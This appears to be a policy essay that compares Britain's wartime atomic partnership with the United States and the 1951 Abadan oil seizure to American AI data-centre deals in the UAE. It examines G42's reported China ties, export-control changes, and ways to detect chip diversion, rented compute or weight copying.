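In Clause 4, Churchill addressed the suspicion that Britain was after commercial gain by giving up any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". Britain lost nothing by this during the war, but it left a future British atomic industry at the discretion of a foreign head of government.

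Clause 5 created the Combined Policy Committee, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. It was to agree on the programme of work in the United States and Britain, review progress, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. Members and their immediate advisers could see everything. Scientists from the two countries working on the same part of the research were to have "full and effective interchange".

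The exchange rules for the large plants were much weaker. Information about how to design, build and run them would pass only under "ad hoc arrangements" that seemed necessary or desirable for finishing the bomb quickly. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, made full use of this wording. His biographer, Robert Norris, explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the phrase let Groves control what the British learned about turning theory into bomb material. Because plant information could be shared only under an arrangement, Groves could refuse a request by not making one.

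Britain could object in the committee, and the agreement contained no voting rule that would have let the Americans overrule the British members. But those members could do little to hurry an American general who already had the plants, staff and budget.

### Montreal, Los Alamos and Hanford

Before Quebec, Britain had moved part of Tube Alloys to allied soil. In late 1942 Halban's heavy-water team left Cambridge for a new laboratory in Montreal, run jointly with Canada, where it would be closer to American colleagues and supplies and out of reach of German bombers. The American restrictions followed almost at once, and the team achieved little in 1943 because it lacked the American materials and reactor data it needed.

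The laboratory recovered in 1944 under the British physicist John Cockcroft. Its scientists designed a research reactor that started up at Chalk River, Ontario, in September 1945, just after the war. Wellerstein writes that even then Groves more or less kept American information from the Canadians. When the British scientists went home to start their own programme, the reactors stayed in Canada.

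Clause 3 also restricted what Britain could do for the French scientists it had taken in. Britain had accepted their help before it promised the United States to keep the results from everyone else. In November 1944 Halban, with British approval, visited his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in newly liberated Paris. Groves regarded the visit as a breach of the Quebec Agreement.

After the Quebec Agreement, many of Britain's leading nuclear scientists moved to the United States. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led the British mission. Some of its members worked on separating uranium-235, and about two dozen worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Wellerstein credits the Los Alamos group with major contributions, so Conant was wrong to think the British had little left to offer.

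The mission's access was uneven. Chadwick was almost the only Briton to see Hanford, the site in Washington State where the Americans made plutonium, and he went there once. At Los Alamos, British scientists learned a good deal about plutonium and how to use it in a bomb, and they came away understanding the weapon much better than the factories that supplied it.

Conant's worry about secrecy proved justified. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, was passing information to the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein considers him the most significant of the wartime atomic spies. The merger gave the United States the help of skilled British physicists, but it also exposed the project to weaknesses in British security checks.

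### The Hyde Park memorandum

Roosevelt and Churchill tried to extend the partnership into peacetime when they met at Hyde Park in September 1944. In a short note they initialled there, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected telling the world about the bomb and said that it might perhaps be used against Japan "after mature consideration". They agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy, "for military and commercial purposes", should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. They also ordered enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had urged both leaders to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb.

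Read literally, the note gave Britain most of what it had failed to get at Quebec. It covered more than wartime needs, and the United States could not end it alone. But few people in Washington knew about it, and those who heard of Roosevelt's promises were unhappy. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" because the president seemed to have settled post-war relations without advice from the Americans who had studied the question.

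When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of what the United States had promised Britain. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* in the summer of 1945. By then Britain, the junior partner, knew more about those promises than the American officials did.

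Britain never exercised its veto. In July 1945 its representatives on the Combined Policy Committee formally agreed to the bomb's use against Japan, as clause 2 required. The minutes, signed by the committee's secretaries, Bundy and Makins, also record advice on what the president might tell Stalin if he asked about the project. British leaders do not seem to have considered refusing consent, and it is hard to see how they could have refused with the war still on and the bombs in American hands.

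### Peace removes the reason to share

In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a statement that they wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The governments then disagreed over what this phrase meant, as Gordon Arneson recounts in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help in restarting it. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that he had never understood the statement to commit the United States to helping Britain build a plutonium plant.

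Attlee had a fair complaint, but "voluntarily" overstated how much choice Britain had. By Britain's own estimates, its project could not have produced a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe. It gave up a programme it could not afford in return for access to a successful one, and the agreement never clearly promised plant designs.

The Americans also objected that an improved agreement might have to go on public record under the United Nations Charter, which could upset talks on international control of the bomb. Some American officials questioned whether they should help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. That exposure had been one reason to move the work to North America during the war, and it was now an argument against returning the knowledge to Britain.

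According to a State Department record, Groves and Anderson drafted a successor to the Quebec Agreement with better terms for Britain. The draft would have replaced the clause that put British commercial rights at the president's discretion, but the governments never adopted it.

Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. According to Andrew Brown, a biographer of Chadwick, the original bill left some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries. The version Truman signed moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission and made passing on "restricted data", including data with civilian uses, punishable by death.

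Congress did not knowingly break a promise to Britain, because it did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the agreement. He said this with hindsight, though, and the mood of 1946 favoured keeping the American monopoly. Still, because the agreement was secret, nobody in Congress had a reason to write an exception for Britain. The UK Parliament's treaty record for the Quebec text, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists the British command paper under 1954.

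### The price of the veto

Uranium was the only thing Britain still had that the Americans needed. In July 1946 the two governments had agreed to temporarily divide new supplies of ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short.

Late in 1947 the United States reopened negotiations. It wanted the surplus ore in Britain, a satisfactory share of the Belgian Congo's output, and limits on how much ore Britain could store. It also wanted to remove clause 2. Robert Lovett, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, later recalled that Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had been very disturbed to find that the United States needed British consent to use its own bombs.

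The result was the modus vivendi, or working arrangement, of 7 January 1948, which replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain lost its veto, and the United States began to receive most of the available ore. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as US law allowed. Arneson concedes that in practice the Americans shared less than Britain would have liked.

The United States and Britain avoided a treaty by recording their modus vivendi as the minutes of a committee meeting. According to speaking notes in the State Department files, a modus vivendi was an informal arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. Avoiding a treaty made agreement quicker but gave Britain no protection against the McMahon Act, which took precedence.

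Britain gave up a lot and got little in return. Its veto over American use of the bomb may not have been worth much, since no president was likely to let another country stop him from using it in a war for survival. The ore was a better bargaining chip because the Americans needed it, but Britain used it to secure only a limited exchange of information that American law could still block.

### Britain's own bomb and the exchange of 1958

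A British cabinet sub-committee had already decided on 8 January 1947 to build an independent bomb. Its members feared that America would return to isolationism and that Britain would stop being a great power, and they had seen the United States withdraw from the wartime exchange. Some American officials were surprised to learn what Britain was doing. In *British Plutonium Production*, a memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, Bush answered that the work did not break the arrangement of January 1948.

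Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the Montebello Islands in Western Australia on 3 October 1952, seven years after the first American test and three years after the first Soviet one. William Penney, who had been in the Los Alamos group, led the bomb's design. The Soviet Union, a rival with stolen information, had therefore tested a bomb before Britain, a partner in the American project. This does not by itself show how much spying helped, because the Soviet Union also had a larger programme and a vast territory to search for uranium.

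Britain hoped that its 1952 test would restore the old exchange, but it did not, partly because the United States tested a true hydrogen bomb a month later. Britain tested its own in November 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union alarmed Americans by launching the first satellite. The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement followed in July 1958 and allowed the two countries to exchange nuclear weapons information, technology and materials.

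The table traces Britain's bargaining position through these years.

| Date | What Britain could offer | What the United States offered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | The leading research and proof that a bomb was feasible | Talks on a possible joint project |
| January 1943 | Experienced scientists, but no large plants | Only information useful in the current war |
| August 1943 | The same scientists, with Churchill's influence over Roosevelt | A place in the research, a veto on use, and no firm right to plant designs |
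| August 1946 | Claims under secret wartime agreements | A ban on sharing restricted data |
| January 1948 | Surplus uranium and the surrender of the veto | Exchange in nine areas, if American law allowed it |
| July 1958 | A working bomb programme of its own | Broad exchange of weapons information and materials |

Delay alone does not explain the changes in Britain's terms shown in the table. Those terms improved between January and August 1943 although Britain's scientific position did not, which shows how much personal diplomacy could do while Roosevelt was alive. The recovery of cooperation in 1958 also depended on Soviet progress. In general, though, Britain did best when it had something the Americans could not quickly replace, and it got the fullest exchange after proving that it could manage without them.

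### What Britain gained and lost

The merger probably achieved Britain's main wartime aim for the project. Britain had started it out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and an ally got it instead. Britain could not have built a bomb before 1945 even if it had kept every scientist at home.

The knowledge that its scientists brought back also shortened Britain's later programme, though nobody can say by how many years. Penney's team had seen a working plutonium design, so it already knew that one was possible. The cost to Britain was relatively small. The Americans spent nearly $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, over 90% of it on factories and bomb material, and none of those factories was in Britain.

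The bargain was weak because Britain owned no plant, held no stock of bombs and had no agreement that bound Congress. When the Americans stopped sharing, Britain had to work out for itself how to make plutonium on an industrial scale. It had also let its home programme run down while its best people were abroad.

Britain could have been more cautious and kept a larger team at home to prepare for a post-war reactor. That would have slowed the joint project slightly and taken scarce people from other war work, so sending almost everyone was reasonable in 1943. Britain's mistake was taking two months to reply to an earlier invitation to talk, when its research was the best in the world.

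### How far the case applies to AI

The Gulf projects are a poor match for Tube Alloys because their sponsor is the stronger partner. The UAE's position is closer to that of wartime Canada, which had uranium and provided sites but received little American information. The British case is a better guide for a middle power, such as Britain, France or South Korea, that is considering putting its researchers and money into an American AI project.

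Another difference is that Britain sent people, who could bring home what they had learned, while the sponsor of an AI project would send chips and model weights. Owning chips doesn't show the sponsor how to build a better model, and the host can stop them from leaving. The sponsor would keep its own copy of the weights but couldn't be sure of deleting the host's. If it broke with the host, it would therefore lose its hardware and perhaps the secrecy of its weights, whereas Britain mainly lost access to American nuclear research in the break of 1946.

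For a junior partner, model weights could be more valuable than anything Britain received. A country with a copy and enough chips could run the finished model without permission. But the copy would soon become outdated, and the country would not learn from it how to train the next model. Groves made a similar distinction when he let British scientists work on the bomb but kept them out of the plants. A partner that wants to be able to leave needs its own people on the training runs and enough computing power at home to use what they learn.

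Knowledge also loses its bargaining value as soon as the other side has it. Britain gave the Americans the MAUD findings before agreeing on any terms, and by the time it asked for some, Conant could disregard that contribution. AI research ideas are just as easy to give away, and a lead in them may last only months. An input that the ally must keep buying keeps its bargaining value longer. British leverage after the war came from uranium ore, and the nearest equivalents today may be the memory chips made in South Korea or the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips.

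## Checking the host's ties to a rival: G42 and China

A sponsor that builds abroad depends on the host to keep its technology from a rival, but the host may already do business with that rival. In Abu Dhabi, the concern is G42, the Emirati company leading the campus. G42 built its early data centres with Chinese equipment, and American officials have worried since at least 2023 that it could pass American technology to China.

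Public evidence doesn't prove that G42 has ever given American AI technology to China. But since July 2026, the United States has had fewer legal means of finding out, because G42 no longer needs a licence to buy American AI chips.

### Four ways technology can leak

Smugglers can take chips out of a data centre or intercept them on the way in. Inspectors can detect this by comparing the serial numbers in the racks with the supplier's delivery records, and they don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 10% are missing, checking 30 gives about the same chance. This works only if the inspectors choose which chips to check and the host has no time to replace the missing ones.

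A rival's company can also rent computing time over the internet, and an inspection would then find no chips missing. To detect this, the operator has to know who its customers are, who owns them and roughly what they are running. A front company in a third country can hide its owner, but its behaviour may still raise suspicion, for instance if an unknown firm suddenly rents thousands of chips for weeks.

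Copying weights is harder to detect because the original stays in place. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, a model that size would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could send in under 40 minutes. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than two and a half days, and a monitoring team might notice it in time. The cap would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

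Staff and business partners can pass know-how to a rival, as Klaus Fuchs did from Los Alamos, and an inventory won't reveal the loss. The sponsor has to rely on background checks, limits on what each person sees, and its own spies, and it may learn of a leak only when the rival's products improve.

### G42's owner and its Chinese suppliers

G42 was founded in 2018, according to Asia Times. Its controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser, as House Oversight Democrats (2026) note in a letter to the Commerce Department's inspector general. He would therefore normally be the official who investigates a leak to a foreign power, even though he controls the company most likely to be suspected of one.

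Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, gave up his American citizenship and became an Emirati. He was once associated with DarkMatter, a cybersecurity firm that American investigators linked to surveillance, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reported in 2023 that the CIA had opened a file on him, though that shows only that the agency was interested in him.

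Huawei, the Chinese technology company under American sanctions, provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to the same New York Times report, cited in Fortune (2023). G42's investment arm also held about $100 million in shares of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List. American companies would then need a licence to export to G42. In the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), he mainly alleged that Xiao belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies whose work supported China's military and its human rights abuses. The committee said it had reviewed documents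 showing this.

The committee also found that G42 had relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI. It linked G42 executives to a Chinese scientist who, it said, had stolen American military-funded research from a Californian university. It warned that doing business with G42 exposed Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI to theft. These findings describe relationships and don't include a specific case of G42 handing over American technology.

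G42 denied what it called "supposed connections to the Chinese government", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). The Commerce Department did not put G42 on the list.

### From Huawei to Microsoft

In December 2023, before Gallagher wrote, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). In February 2024 G42 sold Chinese investments, and Gallagher welcomed the sale.

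At least some of G42's Chinese holdings appear to have stayed in Abu Dhabi. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, an investment firm there, had taken over G42's China fund. The Democrats suggest that G42 was trying to obscure its ties. The transfer may also have been an ordinary sale to a local buyer, but a sponsor that asks for divestment should find out who the buyer is.

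Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after what it called "close consultation" with both governments. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the deal a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei.

The investment came with government assurances. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud division, Core42, says the UAE signed an intergovernmental assurance agreement. G42 then designed what it calls a regulated technology environment, with advice from Microsoft and the American government. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Al Kaissi describes its physical protection against diversion and its controls on who can log in.

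Congress had trouble checking G42's ties to China. In 2024 the UAE's ambassador personally stopped committee staff from meeting G42 and Emirati officials, according to a committee spokesperson cited in *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. The spokesperson said the refusal had made the committee more worried about Microsoft's deal with G42.

### What American intelligence reportedly found

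The most serious allegation is that technology from G42 reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American agencies had learned of this in 2022. The newspaper cited six people, according to *Big Expose* (2025), an Indian news article. Two of them said the technology had passed to Huawei, according to Middle East Eye.

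The sources are anonymous and the intelligence is still secret, so outsiders can't check the claims. Accounts of the report also differ on which missiles benefited. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, names the PL-15 and PL-17, while the Indian article names the PL-15 and PL-10. G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

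The Senate Democrats describe the technology as American, but the headline of the Financial Times article they cite calls it "UAE technology". If it was Emirati, the episode would show that G42 was willing to help a Chinese military supplier, but not that it had broken American export rules. The intelligence also dates from before G42's announced break with Chinese suppliers, so it is weak evidence of what the company does now.

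The Wall Street Journal reported that American agencies had learned from intercepted communications that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the report in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). China could have had that aim without G42's knowledge, but the sponsor would still need to protect its technology.

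The most recent warnings came from Commerce Department staff, who advised in 2025 against loosening controls on the UAE. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* attributes this to three former officials and two other people. According to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*, the staff reported that G42 used Huawei equipment and services and relied on unsecured systems that outsiders might reach. The summary wrongly names Xiao as the head of Core42, so its other details need some caution.

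If the staff were right about Huawei, their account contradicts the Wall Street Journal's report that G42 removed the equipment under American pressure. The two accounts could describe different things, though, such as data centres and office networks. An inspector could settle this quickly, because Huawei equipment is easy to recognise. Reports about what G42's staff or customers have passed on are much harder to check.

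### From licences to an exemption

In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China, but the US and the UAE left much of the detail for later. In July, *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, noted that they were still developing the security measures. The promise also covers only AI. According to Domino Theory, the Chinese air force announced in December that it would join a training exercise in the UAE, and none of the agreement's known terms prevented that.

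Export licences gave the United States a way to enforce the promise. At one point in 2025 the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42 itself, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. In November the department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

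These approvals came with security and reporting requirements, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains. The licences also limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. By July 2026 only a first batch of chips had reached G42.

That month the Commerce Department dropped most of these requirements. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE from two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical or biological weapons to a group that includes close American allies. The department justified the change by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its commitments to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

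The rule still requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to the UAE, but it exempts Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and G42 and Core42. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. Export lawyers don't know whether becoming a U.S. company means registering in an American state or selling a majority stake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 told the outlet only that it already has substantial American ties and will follow the rules.

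An exempt company still can't pass its chips to an unapproved user in the UAE without a licence. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users also apply, and the Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the country. American guidance also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a parent in China, wherever it is located, according to Mondaq.

The conditions attached to individual licences have lapsed, including the limits on Chinese remote access. The Commerce Department expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year and estimates the paperwork saving at $950. Officials also learned from those applications, in advance, who would receive the technology and what for.

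The rules are still changing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and required licences for five other countries. A sponsor should check whether the UAE is one of the five before relying on the July exemption.

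### Has the UAE turned away from China?

Supporters of the deal argue that it gave the UAE a reason to choose the American side. CNAS expects American computing abroad to crowd out Chinese technology and draw undecided countries closer to the United States, if the deals include safeguards. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the UAE had worked to address concerns Washington raised about particular Chinese transactions. He added that the United States had similar concerns about most of its partners, including Canada (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

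The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran alongside the United States during the war, which convinced senior American officials that it was a reliable ally, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The strikes are good evidence that the UAE would side with Washington against Iran, but weaker evidence that it would do so against China, which it has much less reason to fear.

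Critics reply that nobody outside the two governments can verify the promises. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" after the 2025 announcement, The Cipher Brief reported. In an August 2026 letter published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), House members complained that the Commerce Department had given no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen. Warren points out that the UAE belongs to none of the international export control groups, unlike every other country in its new category.

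Both sides could be right. G42 probably did replace much of its Chinese hardware, since American officials, its own executives and several press reports agree that it did. But a company that buys only American chips can still rent them to Chinese customers, and its staff can still talk to former colleagues. Dropping Huawei removed one source of risk, but it also gave G42 access to technology that China wants far more than anything G42 had before.

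The threat of losing its chips would deter the UAE from a breach only if Washington were likely to detect one and willing to punish it. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Xiao later joined its board, according to the Senate Democrats. The White House denies any conflict of interest, but Washington's praise for the UAE is less convincing when the country's security chief is in business with the president's family.

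### What a 1% or 10% loss would give China

Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42, according to the Senate Democrats. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300 chips fill a 100 MW data centre, so lost chips can be converted into lost capacity.

| Chips at risk | Number | 1% loss | 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's authorisation of November 2025 | 35,000 | 350 chips, 1 MW | 3,500 chips, 10 MW |
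| G42's reported yearly share | 100,000 | 1,000 chips, 3 MW | 10,000 chips, 29 MW |
| The whole reported yearly quota | 500,000 | 5,000 chips, 14 MW | 50,000 chips, 143 MW |
| A full 5 GW campus | 1,750,000 | 17,500 chips, 50 MW | 175,000 chips, 500 MW |

If 1% of the yearly chip quota were diverted to China, the chips would be too few to train the most advanced models, which need clusters many times larger, but they could still support military research or run a finished model for many users. A 10% diversion would give China about as much capacity as the first 147 MW that OpenAI powered up in Texas. That capacity would matter more to China than to the United States because Huawei makes so few AI chips.

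The same amount of lost computing power could be more or less useful to a rival depending on whether the rival smuggled chips or rented time on them. Smuggled chips can go into one cluster in China, but someone has to move, install and cool them. Rented time comes with working hardware, but a big training run needs a large block of time on connected chips. Many small rentals across different sites would help mainly with inference.

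Renting out chips also earns the operator money. At the $10 per chip per hour and 70% use that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, 5,000 chips would earn about $307 million a year and 50,000 about $3.1 billion. While demand is strong, G42 could earn the same from permitted customers, so a Chinese customer would be tempting only if it paid more or other customers were scarce.

The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year may turn out to be too low or too high. The July rule sets no yearly limit for exempt companies, but deliveries so far have been far below the quota. The percentages also don't work for model weights, because a thief who copies a model once has all of it.

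### Customer checks, American operators and location checks

Customer checks cover rented computing time, the route that the loss of the licence conditions left most exposed. They are useful only if they identify a customer's real owners and continue after the contract starts, because a legitimate customer can resell its access. G42 says it will keep its existing controls, and in February 2026 it announced plans for a stronger system. Helberg told Congress that the system would use cryptographic tracking and end-user verification to show American officials whether anyone was misusing the clusters. He also called it voluntary, so a sponsor would need a contract to stop G42 from weakening it later.

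American operators make these checks more reliable. A company such as Microsoft or Oracle can keep its own customer records and choose who has administrator access, and it can be prosecuted at home if it breaks American law. If G42's reported share is right, most of the quota may go to companies like these. But an American operator's staff can still be bribed, and the local contractors who maintain the building are also a risk. The operator also earns money from renting out chips, so the sponsor can't assume it will look hard for reasons to refuse a customer.

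Turning G42 into an American company would extend some of this legal control to it. American law enforcement could use a warrant to obtain its data anywhere in the world. One of G42's selling points is that governments can use its data centres without coming under American law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this pitch, so G42 has a commercial reason to prefer a looser arrangement.

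Location checks are meant to detect whether chips have been removed. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 500 km away. If the server were in Abu Dhabi, a chip in Beijing, about 6,000 km away, would need at least 60 milliseconds to reply. A 5-millisecond reply would not rule out Iran, whose coast is less than 500 km from Abu Dhabi, so the operator would need several servers to narrow down the chip's position. If a chip stops answering, an inspector has to find out whether it is broken, switched off or gone.

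A location check doesn't show who is using the chip, so it would never detect a Chinese customer working remotely. A sponsor worried about China should therefore probably spend more on checking customers than on tracking hardware.

These checks work only if someone acts on the results. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau has said that its enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that former officials accuse the department of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling. A sponsor would therefore do better to give the on-site operator the right and duty to cut off a suspicious customer without waiting for a government decision.

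## Estimating the risk of seizure: Abadan, Suez and later cases

A sponsor that prevents every leak can still lose the whole data centre if the host state expropriates it. Expropriation is a state's taking of foreign-owned property on its territory, with or without compensation. No government appears to have expropriated a large AI data centre, so the evidence comes from cases involving an oil company, a canal, a fleet of leased aircraft and a maker of simple chips.

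In all these cases the host could take control of the property but could not always use it. A host that seized AI chips could probably run them for several years before needing replacements from the country it had taken them from. Seized model weights would be easier to use, and the owner could never be sure of recovering every copy.

### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why host governments turn against foreign investors. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), Eden, Lenway and Schuler call his theory the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments. The company has the advantage in the first negotiation because it can still take its money elsewhere. Once it has built a mine or a refinery that it can't move, its assets become "hostages" and the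 host can demand better terms, which makes the original bargain obsolete.

By this reasoning, the American partners in the Abu Dhabi campus were in their strongest position before construction started. At Soliman's price per gigawatt, the first 200 MW cost $6 billion to $10 billion. Lorries could carry the chips and other computing equipment to an airport, so only the remaining 20% to 30% of the cost, or $1.2 billion to $3 billion, is fixed in place. But the host government can stop the lorries, and in 2022 Russia kept hundreds of foreign aircraft from leaving.

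The theory fits oil better than AI. An oil well keeps producing after the foreigners leave, but owners replace AI chips about every four years. Each time, the host must bargain for new chips, and the supplier regains some of its power. Foreign owners in other industries can't count on regaining power this way. In India, foreign manufacturers lost bargaining power over the fifteen years after the government passed restrictive laws.

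### Abadan, 1951 to 1954

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC), now BP, was half-owned by the British government and controlled Iran's oil under a 1933 agreement. According to Time magazine, it produced 700,000 barrels a day in 1950 and supplied a quarter of Britain's oil. Its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world.

Iranians resented how little of AIOC's profit they received. In December 1950 Saudi Arabia began to receive half the profits of the American company Aramco, while AIOC's improved 1949 offer to Iran had never come into force. Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the industry in March 1951, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister the next month. The government told its new oil company to set aside 25% of profits to pay British claims, according to *National Iranian Oil Company*.

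Britain sent warships but did not attack. In August it banned exports of sugar and steel to Iran, blocked Iran's accounts in British banks and withdrew its staff from the oilfields. The last staff left Abadan in October. Iran expected to hire other foreign technicians, but the United States, West Germany and several other countries refused to let theirs go, and only Italy agreed. In July 1952 the Royal Navy forced an Italian tanker carrying Iranian oil into Aden, a British protectorate, and other shipowners stayed away.

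Iran's output fell 96%, from 242 million barrels in 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952. AIOC suffered less because it had other oilfields. According to *Time*, its chairman reported that it had already replaced two-thirds of the lost oil, largely from Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq. The CIA's *Problems in Middle East Oil* lists later production in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq at about 2.3 million barrels a day, nearly four times its figure for Iran before nationalisation.

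Britain also sued Iran at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in May 1951, and in July the court ordered temporary measures to protect the company. A year later it ruled by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. Iran had accepted the court's authority only for disputes about treaties made after its acceptance took effect, according to the ICJ's summary of the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952). Britain argued that the 1933 agreement was also a treaty between the two states. The court disagreed, because Britain had not signed it and it gave neither government any claim on the other. The temporary measures lapsed with the ruling.

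This part of the case applies to data centres. A contract between a host and a foreign company does not by itself give the company's government a right to sue. A sponsor that wants that right needs the host's consent in a treaty before the dispute begins.

By 1953 the boycott had impoverished Iran without returning the oil. Britain and the United States then overthrew Mossadegh. A CIA document quoted in The World's *CIA* (2016) describes the coup as "carried out under CIA direction as an act of US foreign policy", and Britain's MI6 helped organise it. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) records that the CIA gave its Tehran station $1 million in April to bring Mossadegh down. The agency's own history calls the demonstrations that removed him on 19 August "partially spontaneous", so its money may not have been the only cause.

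### What AIOC got back

AIOC did not recover its monopoly. In October 1954 a group of Western companies took over running Iran's oil and agreed to share the profits equally with Iran. AIOC received 40% of the group, five American companies together held 40%, Shell 14% and a French company 6%. According to Hansard (1954), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the other companies would pay AIOC £214 million for their shares and Iran would pay £25 million in compensation.

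These sums were worth less than they appear because most of the money was to be paid over many years. According to The Modern Review (1955), an Indian magazine, the other companies would pay £32.4 million, plus 10 cents on each barrel they exported until the total reached $510 million. At $2.80 to the pound, $510 million was £182 million, so the two parts add up to the official £214 million. Reaching $510 million would take 5.1 billion barrels, or 20 years of exports at Iran's 1950 output. Discounted at 6% a year, £182 million spread over 20 years would have been worth about £104 million. Iran's output later grew well beyond the 1950 level, so AIOC probably received the money sooner.

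Iran's £25 million was also a compromise. *The Ambassador in Iran (Henderson) to the Department of State* (Henderson, 1954) shows that the two sides first settled on a balance of £76 million in the company's favour, then subtracted £51 million that Iran would have received under the unratified offer of 1949. Iran would pay the rest without interest in ten yearly instalments from 1957, and could deduct them from the company's tax bill.

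AIOC's shares rose from £5 just after the withdrawal in October 1951 to a record £18 in November 1954, partly because the starting price reflected a panic and the company had greatly expanded elsewhere. Anthony Nutting, the Foreign Office minister, presented the rise to Parliament as evidence of a good settlement. Herbert Morrison, who had been Foreign Secretary when Iran nationalised the oil, credited patience, and Nutting added "a little resolution and determination", but nobody in the exchange mentioned the coup.

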